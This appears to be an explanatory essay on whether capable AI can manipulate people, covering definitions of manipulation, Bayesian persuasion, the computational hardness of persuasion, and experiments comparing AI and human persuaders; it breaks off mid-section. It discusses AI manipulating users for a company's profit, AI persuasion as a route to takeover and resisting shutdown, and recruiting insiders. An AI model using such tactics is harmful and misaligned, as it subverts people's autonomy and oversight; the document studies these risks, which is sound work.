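# Can a more capable AI manipulate people, and would understanding human psychology make it respect their interests?

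## What counts as manipulation, and what would respecting human interests require?

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do by communicating with them. Most of it now happens through chatbots built on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and write replies in ordinary language. People consult these chatbots about politics, money, health and shopping, and researchers have run experiments with many thousands of participants to measure how much a conversation can change someone's opinions or spending. The subject overlaps with an older question in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm: would a machine that understood people very well treat them well? Both topics depend on words that people use loosely in everyday speech, and a single conversation can show how their meanings differ.

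### A bank's adviser and its customer

Ruth, a retired teacher with £20,000 in savings, asks her bank's AI adviser whether to leave the money where it is. The bank has set up the adviser to recommend a growth fund that would earn the bank a larger fee. The adviser shows her twenty years of the fund's returns, including the year it lost a quarter of its value. It states the fee, discloses that the bank would earn more if she moved her money, and explains why the risk may suit someone who will not need the money soon. Ruth can check the figures, ask about the bad year and say no. The adviser is using rational persuasion, which means offering reasons and evidence that the listener can inspect and reject.

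If the adviser changed one sentence to say, falsely, that the fund has never had a losing year, it would be deceiving Ruth, because deception means deliberately causing a false belief. Lying is only the most obvious way to do that. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Manipulation* (2025), gives the example of an airline ticket on sale for "just $199", with no mention of the fees that bring the price to $299. The adviser could likewise quote only the last five years of returns, all of them good, and give Ruth a false picture of the fund even though every figure was true.

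Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or corrupting the listener's reasoning. Deception is one form of it, but manipulation doesn't require falsehood. Suppose Ruth mentioned early in the chat that she dreads becoming a burden to her daughter, and the adviser brings up that dread in message after message until moving the money feels like the only relief. The adviser has told her nothing false, but she has stopped weighing the fund on its merits.

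Coercion and nudging are two other kinds of influence, closely related to manipulation. Threatening to call in Ruth's overdraft unless she buys would be coercion. Sunstein uses the term for threatened or actual force and extends it to an employer who threatens to fire someone. He notes that coercion is usually open, since a threat has to be understood to work. Nudging changes how the options are presented but leaves them all available. For example, the bank's form might arrive with the growth fund already ticked, and Ruth could untick it with one click.

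Philosophers disagree about whether nudges are manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) describes a surgeon who quotes a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate because patients then agree more often. Defenders reply that the surgeon has to phrase the number somehow. But the fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't excuse every way of using it. Passengers on a packed subway car can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't excuse a man who shoves a rival for a job out through the closing doors.

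From here on, persuasion means any attempt to change what someone believes or does through communication, whether by fair or unfair means. The Oxford researcher Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, limits the word to giving people reasons and contrasts it with manipulation. The broad sense suits the experiments better because most of them count any change of mind, however it came about.

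Ruth is invented, but her situation is plausible. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose a book to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the titles as "sponsored" without telling the readers. With a search page that ranked those titles near the top, 22.4% of readers chose one. With a chatbot instructed to push them, 61.2% did, and fewer than one in four of those readers reported noticing any bias.

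### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) provides the definition of manipulation that AI researchers at Google DeepMind use. An AI's output is manipulative if it meets three conditions. It must be likely to convince people to form, strengthen or change a belief, preference or behaviour. It must do so by exploiting heuristics (mental shortcuts) and cognitive biases (the predictable errors those shortcuts produce), or by misrepresenting information. And it must be likely to subvert or degrade people's decision-making in the process.

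Those three parts do not include intention, although many philosophers treat it as essential to manipulation. Leaving it out lets us judge what Ruth's adviser wrote to her without first settling whether a language model intends anything. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) does include intent, as one of four aspects to examine, along with incentives, covertness and harm. The word "deliberately" in the usual definition of deception raises the same difficulty. For an AI, it is safest to read it as covering cases where a false belief serves a goal the system is pursuing, whatever is happening inside it.

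No definition of manipulation is generally accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups the candidates into accounts based on bypassing reason, on trickery and on pressure, and each has counterexamples. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing and tells no lies, yet most people would call the nagging manipulative. Frightening pictures of the dangers of smoking work largely through emotion but do not seem manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their own distinction is hard to apply in practice, since a fitness coach may cite sound medical evidence and shame the client's body in the same session. It is therefore better to treat manipulation as a matter of degree than to expect to classify every conversation as manipulative or not.

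The definition does distinguish between two kinds of harm. Process harm is the damage that the persuasion itself does to a person's reasoning, while outcome harm comes from what follows. If Ruth hears the honest version of the conversation and the fund collapses the next year, she suffers outcome harm but no process harm. She suffers process harm if she hears the version that preys on her fear, even if the fund doubles. El-Sayed and colleagues offer a similar case in which an AI uses fair arguments to persuade someone to eat a healthier diet and the person then develops an eating disorder. They add that outcomes are hard to judge in advance, because the same advice to count calories helps one user and endangers another who is already underweight.

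Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues build their tests on this distinction in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). They measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics such as false urgency (its propensity) separately from how much people's beliefs and actions then change (its efficacy). They hold that manipulation always involves process harm, but that it causes outcome harm only if it succeeds and the change goes against the person's interests.

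The book experiment is a fair test of whether steering people harms them if it leaves them no worse off. When Salvi and colleagues offered readers a dollar in place of their book, those whom the chatbot had steered kept the book about as often as everyone else, so they do not seem to have ended up with books they disliked. When the researchers then revealed which titles were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups. Most readers did not mind enough to give up their book, but some did, even though they had learned only how they came to choose it.

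Process harm damages autonomy, a person's ability to form beliefs and make choices by their own reasoning. Philosophers disagree about what that ability requires, but this short definition is enough to show why a capability gap between an AI and the people it deals with matters. El-Sayed and colleagues do not count an argument as rational persuasion if the listener cannot understand its language or technical terms. Similarly, if the case Ruth's adviser makes rests on a market model that she could not follow in a month of study, she can't evaluate the reasons for herself, and her consent rests on trust. There is nothing wrong with trusting an expert, but Ruth has lost the protection of rational persuasion, which is the chance to find a flaw in the argument and refuse, so she depends on the adviser's honesty.

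### Wants, interests and the right to decide

An AI might predict what Ruth wants, serve her interests, or respect her right to decide. People often confuse these. Her interests are what is good for her, whether or not she wants it or has thought of it.

Research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals they ought to, often distinguishes what people want from what benefits them. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Iason Gabriel (2020) distinguishes systems that follow a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (what their behaviour suggests they prefer), preferences under ideal conditions, interests or values. He asks whether an AI agent should do what a person intends or what is good for them, and what it should do if the person is reasoning badly. Preferences are a poor stand-in for interests because people want things that harm them,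 as *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) notes. Preferences also adapt, so someone with few options may stop wanting what they cannot get. Developers still rely on preferences because signs of them, such as clicks, are easy to count. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that a person may click on a link without benefiting from it or expressing anything they value. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more moderately that preferences are useful evidence of people's values but a bad target for AI systems.

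Each of the three can occur without the other two. Suppose the bank's software learns from Ruth's account that she buys almost anything on the day her pension arrives, and times its offers to match. The software predicts her behavior very well, but the offers do her no good and their timing bypasses her judgment. Now suppose the bank blocks every large transfer to a new recipient and allows no appeal. That rule uses no model of Ruth and applies regardless of her wishes, but it may still save her from fraud. Finally, suppose a program states the fee and the risk, then carries out whatever order she types. It leaves the decision entirely to her, but it has no model of what she wants, and she may lose everything she has.

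Some would say that deciding for oneself is one of a person's interests, perhaps an important one. Sunstein, writing about paternalism, suggests that people may have a right to make mistakes and to direct their own lives. Even if that counts as an interest, Ruth's interest in her savings can conflict with her interest in running her own affairs. To respect human interests, a system has to find out what is good for people, but it also has to give that weight when another goal competes with it and leave people room to decide, and neither of these is a matter of knowledge.

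Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to infer what others believe, want and feel, and to predict what they will do. The everyday word "empathy" covers both knowing what another person feels, which is cognitive empathy, and being moved by it, which is affective empathy. A skilled con artist has a lot of cognitive empathy and little affective empathy, while a toddler who bursts into tears because another child is crying may have the reverse. An adviser that detects Ruth's dread of becoming a burden could use that knowledge to reassure her or to frighten her into a purchase.

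### How an experiment measures persuasion

Researchers cannot observe beliefs directly, so they ask people to rate how much they agree with a statement. In the experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with a human or an AI trying to persuade them, and rated the statement again. A control group rated the same kind of statement before and after chatting with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic.

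The control group is there because ratings drift. People answer a little differently the second time for reasons unrelated to any argument. Suppose, with invented figures, that both groups start at an average of 45, that the persuaded group ends at 58 and the control group at 47. The effect is the difference between the two final averages:

effect = 58 − 47 = 11 percentage points

The change within the persuaded group is 13 points, but two of those would have appeared anyway. Because people are assigned to groups at random, the remaining 11 can be attributed to the persuasion. The first rating is still useful because adjusting for it makes the estimate more precise. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used essentially the same measure with 76,977 participants.

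An effect of 11 points is an average shift, not the share of people who changed sides. Everyone might have moved a little, or a few people a long way. Simon compares a shift of about ten points to entering a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring wine. The size of an effect also depends on the control group. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs one-sided information cards to read, so their results measure what a conversation adds to reading and cannot be compared directly with Hackenburg's.

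Ratings also don't measure what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the signing of real petitions by more than ten percentage points, but found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour. Some experiments therefore measure behaviour directly. In one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) let people give any part of a £1 bonus to charity, so each percentage-point increase in the share donated meant an extra penny per person.

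These numbers don't measure whether the persuasion was fair. An 11-point shift could come from good evidence or from fear, so Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of belief and behaviour change "persuasive efficacy" and avoid the word "manipulative". Showing that an AI manipulated people requires examining what it wrote as well as what they did afterwards.

### Two questions

The first question is whether an AI much more capable than the people it talks to could steer their beliefs and choices in ways that threaten their autonomy. The second is whether a system that models human minds well would, for that reason, respect human interests. Answering one does not answer the other. Showing that an AI could manipulate people at will would not show that it would want to or that anyone would direct it to. If understanding people did make an AI care about their welfare, a kind and very persuasive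 AI adviser might still manage a person's life for their own good and leave them few decisions of their own. An AI that persuades poorly could be completely indifferent to people's interests and damage them in ways that involve no persuasion.

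## Why might a more capable AI be able to manipulate people?

Good human persuaders work out what a listener cares about, choose their words to suit, keep at it and learn from the results. The usual argument is that a more capable AI could do each of these things better than a person can. A bank's AI adviser, for example, could become a better manipulator just by improving at these ordinary skills.

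A human adviser who meets a client for twenty minutes forms a rough picture of her. An AI that had handled her account for years could know when she worries about money, whom she consults before a big decision and which arguments have persuaded her before. The more accurate its model of her, the better it can predict her response to a message before sending it.

An AI that can predict people's reactions can use those predictions to choose among many possible messages. A person preparing a sales pitch considers a few versions and uses the one that feels right. An AI could write a thousand, estimate Ruth's reaction to each, and send the one most likely to work. If the version that plays on her dread of becoming a burden scores highest, the AI will send it unless someone has built in a reason to reject it. Selecting messages only for their effect leads from persuasion to manipulation, because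 the system will use unfair methods whenever they work better than fair ones.

An AI can also be more patient. Human persuaders get tired, lose their tempers and have limited time for each person. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an online essay, identifies time for personal interaction as the main bottleneck on persuasion today. Friends and partners probably shape people's views far more than advertisements do, but no campaign can build a close relationship with every voter. An AI could talk to each of a million people for an hour a day, so the essay concludes that it might influence opinion a great deal without superhuman skill.

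Finally, an AI can learn from far more conversations than a person can. A salesperson might have a few thousand serious conversations in a year, and most of what she learns stays with her. Many copies of an AI model can talk to people at once, and if a developer trains the model on records of those conversations, every copy learns from them. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton compares this to a doctor who has seen 100 million patients and notices patterns that a doctor who has seen a thousand would miss.

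These advantages reinforce one another, since more practice improves the AI's model of the listener and a better model makes the search more accurate. None of them requires the AI to want anything for itself, because a company that wanted to sell growth funds could supply the goal.

### An adult and a three-year-old

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and later won a Nobel Prize, left Google in May 2023 and began warning about AI. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports that he told a conference that month that AI models could learn manipulation from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli, and that people would not realise what was going on. He also said that an AI that couldn't act directly could get people to act for it. Hogg's *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'* (2023) reports that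 he made the same point on television that October, when discussing how an AI might stop people from switching it off.

In August 2025, Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that AI systems might one day control humans as easily as an adult can bribe a three-year-old with candy, Matt Egan reported for CNN. Hinton has also proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts as a safeguard.

The comparison holds for prediction. An adult can predict fairly well what a small child will do when the candy appears, but the child doesn't know what the adult is trying to achieve and can't imagine how the adult thinks. An AI could have the same advantage over an adult. Ruth's trouble with the adviser's market model is a mild example of this.

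But the adult's power over the child depends on much more than intelligence. The adult owns the candy, decides when to leave the playground and can pick the child up and carry it. Adults resort to bribes because a better argument achieves little with a toddler who can't follow it. The child also has only three years' experience of the world and nobody else to consult. Ruth has heard sales pitches for fifty years, and she can phone her daughter, ask a rival bank's AI or complain to a regulator. The comparison supports the claim that a large gap in understanding lets one party choose incentives that the other will follow, but it doesn't show that an AI could do this by talking, without also controlling things that people want.

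### How good would an AI have to be?

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom included social manipulation among the six "superpowers" that he thought would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists the others as hacking, strategy, technology research, economic productivity and the ability to improve its own intelligence. An AI might use social manipulation to win support, encourage people to act as it wished and escape human control. An AI that lacked social skills but was very good at AI research could use that ability to build them.

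Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, so being a better talker than any living politician would not be enough. The same guide quotes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compares a supercomputer and people to a man and a mouse. Davis asks whether an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison, since an elephant has a far bigger brain but no particular control over what mice do.

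*Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, sets a lower bar for superhuman persuasion. Linch ranks persuaders from median humans, through median professionals working in their own specialism, to peak humans, such as Bill Clinton in a face-to-face political discussion or Zhou Enlai in diplomacy. Linch defines superhuman persuasion as doing meaningfully better than peak humans on several important dimensions. It doesn't require hypnosis or a secret phrase that affects the mind as malicious code affects a computer.

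Linch's argument has five steps. First, current AI is within the human range of persuasive ability. Second, AI can become much more persuasive than the best humans and is reasonably likely to do so soon. Third, that ability would be important in many of the earliest and most probable routes to an AI takeover. Fourth, even without a takeover, it could do catastrophic harm by spreading false beliefs at a dangerous time or by locking in preferences that people would have dropped on reflection. Fifth, society should therefore do much more to counter it. The last three steps depend on the second, for which the evidence is indirect because no one has yet encountered a superhuman persuader. On the first step, Linch (2026) judges in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that AI is ahead of professionals in experiments but probably not in the wider world. Linch also now thinks superhuman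 persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before AI research is fully automated.

Linch defines persuasion broadly, including mass movements as well as conversations, and changing what people expect others to do. A general who would never support a coup on its merits might join one if an AI convinced him that all the other generals already had. But Linch excludes crude threats and payments, so Hinton's candy wouldn't count unless offering it took some skill.

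An AI might also become extremely persuasive without any trickery. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that the easiest way to persuade someone to act is to find an action that really is in their interests and show them the evidence. A very capable AI could be better than any human at finding actions that benefit both the listener and whoever runs the AI. Binder treats this honest persuasion as a lower limit on how persuasive an AI could be, and expects even that limit to be well above human ability.

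This is only partly reassuring. Suppose twenty savings products would each be better for Ruth than her present account, and the adviser recommends the one that earns the bank the most. Everything the adviser says may be true, and Ruth gains from the switch, but the bank has chosen which of the possible gains she gets.

### Steering a perfectly rational judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* that a persuader can profitably steer even a listener who has no weaknesses. Their listener is Bayesian, which means she updates her beliefs on evidence exactly as probability theory requires.

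In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the correct verdict and considers convicting an innocent person as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Before any investigation, both believe this probability is 0.3. The prosecutor chooses which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call. The law requires him to report the full outcome truthfully, and the judge knows exactly which investigation he chose and why.

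With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If an investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor can get more convictions than either by designing a test with two possible results, g (pointing to guilt) and i (pointing to innocence). A guilty defendant always gets g. An innocent one gets i with probability 4/7 and g with probability 3/7, so only i is conclusive.

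For every 100 defendants, the outcome is:

| | Result g: convicted | Result i: acquitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| All | 60 | 40 | 100 |

When the judge sees g, she works out the probability of guilt with Bayes's rule:

P(g) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

P(guilty | g) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

That just reaches her threshold, so she convicts. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she settles ties in the prosecutor's favour. If she didn't, he could make the test slightly stricter.) She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% of all defendants are innocent.

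The prosecutor has raised convictions from none to 60, but she is right no more often than before. The table shows 30 correct convictions and 40 correct acquittals, or 70 correct verdicts in 100. She would also have got 70 right by acquitting everyone without looking at any evidence.

He can't push the figure any higher, because probability theory fixes the average of her beliefs. Across all the results she might see, her probability of guilt must average out to the 0.3 she started with, and here it does:

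0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3

The prosecutor can make the judge more or less sure of guilt in particular cases, but her beliefs across all cases must still average out to the starting probability. Every innocent person he gets convicted must be grouped with a guilty one to keep the probability at 0.5, and there are only 30 guilty people. In general, the share of cases he can win is at most the starting probability divided by the threshold for conviction. If the judge convicted only at 0.9, he could win at most 0.3/0.9, or one case in three. A listener who requires more certainty before acting is therefore harder to steer, even by someone who designs the evidence perfectly.

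A listener who reasons carefully can therefore still be steered when someone else decides what evidence will exist. An AI adviser that chose which comparisons to run for Ruth would be in the prosecutor's position even if it reported every result in full. But the judge knows how the test was designed and could always ignore it, so on average it can't leave her worse off. It harms the 30 innocent defendants instead. And because her reasoning works perfectly throughout, it would be odd to call this manipulation under the first section's definition.

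The model leaves out the capability gap. Both parties start with the same beliefs, and the prosecutor's power comes from choosing the investigation, not from being cleverer. Cleverness could still help him a lot if it let him estimate the judge's threshold for convicting more precisely, even if she makes no mistakes. Suppose her threshold is 0.5 but he believes it is 0.4. He designs a looser test that gives g to 45 innocent people along with the 30 guilty ones, hoping for 75 convictions. When the judge sees g, she calculates a probability of guilt of 30/75, or 0.4, and acquits them all. If he knew only that her threshold was between 0.5 and 0.6, he would have to design the test for 0.6 to be sure of convictions, and he would get 50 instead of 60.

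The prosecutor also needs the judge to trust the report. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* drops the assumption that nobody can tamper with it, using the example of a central bank whose announcements a political leader sometimes dictates. Suppose the judge knows that the prosecutor changes one report in five to g, but can't tell which. She then trusts each g less, so to keep his 60% he has to order a stricter test that gives g to only 2/7 of innocent people. He can keep his 60% this way as long as he dictates no more than three reports in seven. Beyond that, no test would be strict enough and she would never convict.

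Real listeners seldom know how a speaker chose the evidence or how often speakers doctor it. They also respond to fear and flattery, which the model leaves out. The mathematics also requires a list of all the relevant states the world might be in. For a judge that list is "guilty" and "innocent", but the economist Karthik Tadepalli, in a post applying Bayesian persuasion to AI, thinks it would be practically impossible to write down for most real decisions. The example is best taken as proof that a rational person can be steered, not as an estimate of how much an AI could steer one.

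### Hard to find, easy to accept

Finding the prosecutor's best test takes only school algebra, but most persuasion involves many facts that affect one another, and choosing among them can be extremely difficult. Wojtowicz (2024) uses the tools of computer science to measure that difficulty in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, a paper at the AI, Ethics, and Society conference.

In Wojtowicz's version of the problem, a persuader holds a collection of true facts and must work out whether revealing any selection of them would raise the listener's belief in some claim above a threshold. The effects of the facts can't simply be added up, because each new fact may change what the others mean. Suppose a lawyer wants to show that a man was in his office on Tuesday night. The fact that his light was on helps, but it stops helping if the listener learns that the cleaner comes on Tuesdays. It helps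 again if the listener also learns that the cleaner has no key to that room.

Each additional fact doubles the number of possible selections. Twenty facts allow about a million, and forty allow about a trillion. Wojtowicz proved that the problem is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check whether a proposed selection works, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose answers are quick to check. Computer scientists widely believe that no method solves such problems quickly in every case. In the worst case, the computation needed for the search can grow exponentially with the number of facts.

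The published proof has a gap. It converts exact cover, a known hard puzzle, into a persuasion problem. Exact cover means choosing sets that together contain every item exactly once. But the conversion also allows sets that overlap in pairs, as long as no item is in all of them. For example, the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} pass, although they contain every item twice. The theorem is still true, because another hard puzzle, set cover, converts correctly. In that version, the persuader has to rule out every rival explanation with as few facts as possible, because each fact revealed also slightly weakens support for the claim.

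Finding a persuasive set of facts is therefore harder than checking one, and the persuader needs to do only the finding. If the adviser sends Ruth five facts about the growth fund, she can confirm that they are true and that together they favour buying it. To learn whether five other facts would have favoured leaving her money alone, she would have to search for them herself. Wojtowicz suggests that people accept stories from others, even when all the information is public, because putting the stories together themselves would take too much work.

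This imbalance should favour the party with more computing power, which can examine far more selections while the listener still sees only the one chosen. This is an inference from the theorem, which concerns the worst case. Wojtowicz notes that cherry-picking is sometimes easy, and then a person can do it as well as a machine. The number of possible selections also grows exponentially with the number of facts, so if an AI had to try every selection, a computer a million times faster than another could handle only about twenty more facts in the same time. The AI's advantage is likely to be larger when it can settle for a selection that is good enough.

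The theorem also assumes a trusting listener, who updates on the facts she is shown without asking why she was shown those ones. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge would ask, and Ruth could too. She could also have a second AI look for the best case against the fund, but that would help only if the second AI was comparably capable and did not share the first one's goal.

### Why people might be hard to manipulate

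The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than most of us assume. If listening to others had usually harmed our ancestors, they would have stopped listening. Evolution therefore favoured people who checked what they heard against what they already believed, demanded reasons for surprising claims and kept track of who had proved reliable. He also argues that propaganda and political campaigns have changed far fewer minds than their reputations suggest. *Risks from AI persuasion* accepts a similar evolutionary argument and doubts that a short conversation with an untrusted party will often change how someone acts on important matters. Because winning people over has long mattered for survival and reproduction, evolution may also have brought humans closer to the limit of possible skill in persuasion than in mathematics, where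 machines had more room to overtake them.

One reply is that these defences developed against human speakers. A long, thoughtful letter from a person is some evidence of good will because it took effort to write, but a chatbot can produce one with almost no effort. A more serious difficulty is that tracking who is reliable offers little protection against a source that has been reliable. If an AI has given Ruth correct answers about her tax and her medicines for two years, Mercier's account predicts that she will trust it, and she will have good reason to. Vigilance should make it hard for a strange chatbot to talk people into something harmful in one sitting, but it protects them much less against a trusted adviser that only occasionally misleads them.

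Another reason for doubt is that language models learn about people mainly from text, not from trying to change someone's mind and seeing what happens. In mathematics or programming, a computer can check an answer at once and training can use the result, but it may take months to find out whether a conversation changed someone's mind permanently. Hiring enough people to practise on would also be expensive. A developer could train a model against simulated listeners instead, but the model might then learn what persuades other AIs rather than people.

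Practice data is less scarce where companies can record the result of persuasion, such as whether a customer bought a book or a donation arrived. Companies that run chatbots also hold vast numbers of conversations in which people say outright that they have changed their minds. General knowledge may make up for some of the missing practice. Hackenburg and colleagues attributed the AI's lead over human experts in their experiments largely to how much information it could supply, and how quickly. Practice data will probably remain scarce for rare, high-stakes persuasion, such as winning over a general, because nobody can rehearse it thousands of times. This suggests that dangerous skill should appear in selling before it appears in high-level politics.

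Even with unlimited practice, greater intelligence might bring smaller and smaller gains. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, asks how much "headroom" there is above human performance in the tasks that matter. Noughts and crosses has none, because a careful person already plays perfectly. The weather is so chaotic that even a vastly better mind could not forecast it much further ahead. If people are similarly chaotic, an AI may not be able to predict or steer them far beyond what human persuaders already manage. Improvements may also provoke defences. Grace imagines people soon becoming more resistant to better advertisements, and brilliant virtual defence lawyers opposing brilliant virtual prosecutors. She guesses that there is a lot of headroom, though she doesn't think it obvious.

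Grace adds that intelligence is only one source of power. Money, allies, social standing and evident trustworthiness also help, and an AI may lack them. People with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is a useful but modest advantage. Yet she also pictures a world where AIs own nothing and everyone treats them with suspicion, but they speak so movingly that people are always at risk of willingly handing them power.

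One answer to the diminishing-returns argument is that a slight advantage may be enough. A commenter on Grace's essay points out that an AI only slightly better than people at business could outcompete most of them almost immediately. Small advantages also add up over many attempts. As an invented example, suppose an AI needs one helper inside a company and has a 2% chance of persuading any particular employee. If it approaches 100 employees and their answers are independent, its chance of persuading at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. But this assumes that no other employee reports the approach. A company where people report strange requests is much safer than its employees' individual resistance would suggest, and an AI that has to stay hidden can't make many attempts.

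A more capable AI could also become superhuman at persuasion just by combining the best skills of many human persuaders. Most people can be persuaded by someone, but not all by the same person. Suppose three speakers each win over a different 30 people in an audience of 100, one through warmth, one through detailed evidence and one through moral conviction. A system that had all three styles and knew which to use on whom could persuade 90, far more than any of the speakers, without using a technique that humans lack.

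This argument gives good reason to doubt that the best human persuader marks the upper limit, but its strength depends on whether persuasive skills can be separated from the people who have them. A former soldier may persuade other soldiers because he served, and a sister may persuade her sibling because of their relationship. An AI can imitate how they talk, but it can't honestly claim their history, though it could lie about its own or recruit the sister. Famous political persuaders are also an uncertain guide, since most of them rose to power once, in unusual circumstances, and it is hard to tell how much they owed to skill. The argument makes it plausible that an AI could be somewhat more persuasive than the best humans, but it gives much less support to the idea that an AI could talk anyone into anything.

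People can also refuse to listen to an AI, even one that can out-debate them, as Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* Participants in an experiment have agreed to sit through the conversation, but a person at home can close the chat or never open it. Tadepalli thinks this helps explain why strong results in experiments have not produced similar effects in daily life.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people won't be able to simply send a powerful AI away like a salesman, because trusting what it says will usually be in their own interest. The difficulty will be noticing when something is wrong and caring enough to investigate. Walking away also protects only the person who does it. If the AI has already persuaded Ruth's daughter, Ruth may hear its case from her daughter, whom she would never turn away.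 For now, Ruth can easily close the chat. If the AI also paid her bills, tracked her prescriptions and had saved her from two frauds, leaving would make her life harder every week, and she would have little reason to suspect the one recommendation that served the bank.

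## Do current models out-persuade people?

Researchers can test part of this argument by giving a person and an AI the same cause to argue for and measuring how much each sways a listener. In the first such tests, AI models did about as well as ordinary writers. By 2026 they were beating champion debaters and professional fundraisers, at least in text conversations with paid strangers.

### From parity to a lead

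Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* in April 2024. Its researchers picked 28 topics on which few people hold firm opinions, such as ethical rules for space exploration. They asked people to write arguments of about 250 words, promising a bonus to the most persuasive writer, and had several Claude models argue for the same claims. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading one argument. The human arguments raised support slightly more than those of Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

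The human writers had no particular training in persuasion, and neither they nor the models could answer a reader's doubts. Anthropic also averaged each model's results over four sets of instructions, the most effective of which allowed the model to invent facts, statistics and sources.

Later experiments moved from single messages to conversation. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) had people debate either GPT-4 or another person over several short rounds. In most of these comparisons, though, the human persuaders had little to gain by trying hard. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with a quiz in which the persuaders were either ordinary online participants or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money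 when a quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. For each of ten two-choice questions, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

Quiz takers gave the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, and the answer human persuaders argued for 59.9% of the time. Both figures include people who would have picked that answer anyway, so a more informative comparison is with people who took the quiz alone, who got 70.2% of the answers right.

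| Persuader | Correct answers when steered right | Correct answers when steered wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude helped quiz takers more than human persuaders did when it argued for right answers, and misled them more when it argued for wrong ones. Its lead over the human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by roughly a point with each further question. Most of the decline came on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had stayed confident of a right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 did no better overall than the first experiment's human persuaders, but it was better at misleading people.

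Those humans were motivated amateurs. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) staged 100 formal debates between 20 experienced debaters and Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta released in 2024. The AI won 51.2% of the judges' verdicts and ranked sixth of the 21 contestants by average score.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no clear average difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. The average gap was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour (Hedges' g), with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.09. A standard deviation measures how widely individual results are spread.

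The results behind that average vary a lot. Hölbling and colleagues estimated that about three quarters of the variation reflected real differences between the studies and a quarter reflected chance. Their search ended in May 2025, but five of the twelve comparisons they pooled used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old by then, and seven used a single written message with no conversation. When they analysed several features of the studies together, conversations did much better than single messages. But in the same analysis GPT-3 also came out as more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe, and they warn that twelve results are too few to support so many estimates. The meta-analysis is reasonable evidence that AI had no general advantage in the early studies, but it provides little evidence about how persuasive a 2026 model would be in a live conversation.

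### Debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues, whose study was described earlier, ran the most demanding comparison so far. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. Three were about ten statements on British policy, and the fourth was about donations to charity. Software randomly assigned listeners to partners, and nobody told them whether they were talking to a person. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

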